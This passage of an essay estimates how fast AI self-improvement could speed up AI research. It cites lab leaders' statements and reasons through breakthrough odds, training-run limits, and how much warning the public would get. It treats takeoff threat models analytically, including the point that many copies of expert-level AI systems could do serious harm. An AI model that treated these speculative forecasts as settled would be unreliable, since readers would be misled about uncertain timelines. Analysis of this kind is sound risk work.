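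In November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be contributing a lot without making progress accelerate. The October report is the better evidence on acceleration because it drew on an internal index of capability over time.

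Lambert's explanation in *Lossy self-improvement* fits much of this. He expects AI to become very good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He also expects diminishing returns from more agents, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and a person can supervise only so many. Few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. He therefore expects roughly linear progress. But the limit on supervision would matter much less if an AI learned to choose the tasks well.

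### A breakthrough could come suddenly

Researchers don't yet have a good method for constructing datasets, but that is little evidence about when they will find one. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance each year, the chance of one within three years is 27%, however long researchers have already waited. A long wait is some evidence that the yearly chance is low. But if AI let researchers do five years of work in one, the chance for that year would rise from 10% to 41%.

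In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The best reason for doubt is that agents have mostly recombined known methods so far. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents had no internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Even a sudden discovery would take time to use. If a full training run takes three months, a laboratory can complete at most four consecutive runs a year, unless the discovery also makes training faster. This makes an overnight takeoff much less likely than one over twelve months.

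### Danger without a takeoff

A data shortage limits how quickly a company can build a better model, but not how many copies of the current one it can run. A large number of AI systems as capable as human experts could do serious harm. The best reply to this concern is that slower progress would bring extra time, which some of those most worried about AI welcome. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish of the safety group Palisade Research, according to Transformer.

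Where the data comes from also affects how much warning people would get. If Reed is right, AI will acquire most new abilities while working for customers, who can see what it does. If Forethought is right, the fastest progress will happen inside a company's data centre, before most of the world has used the result.
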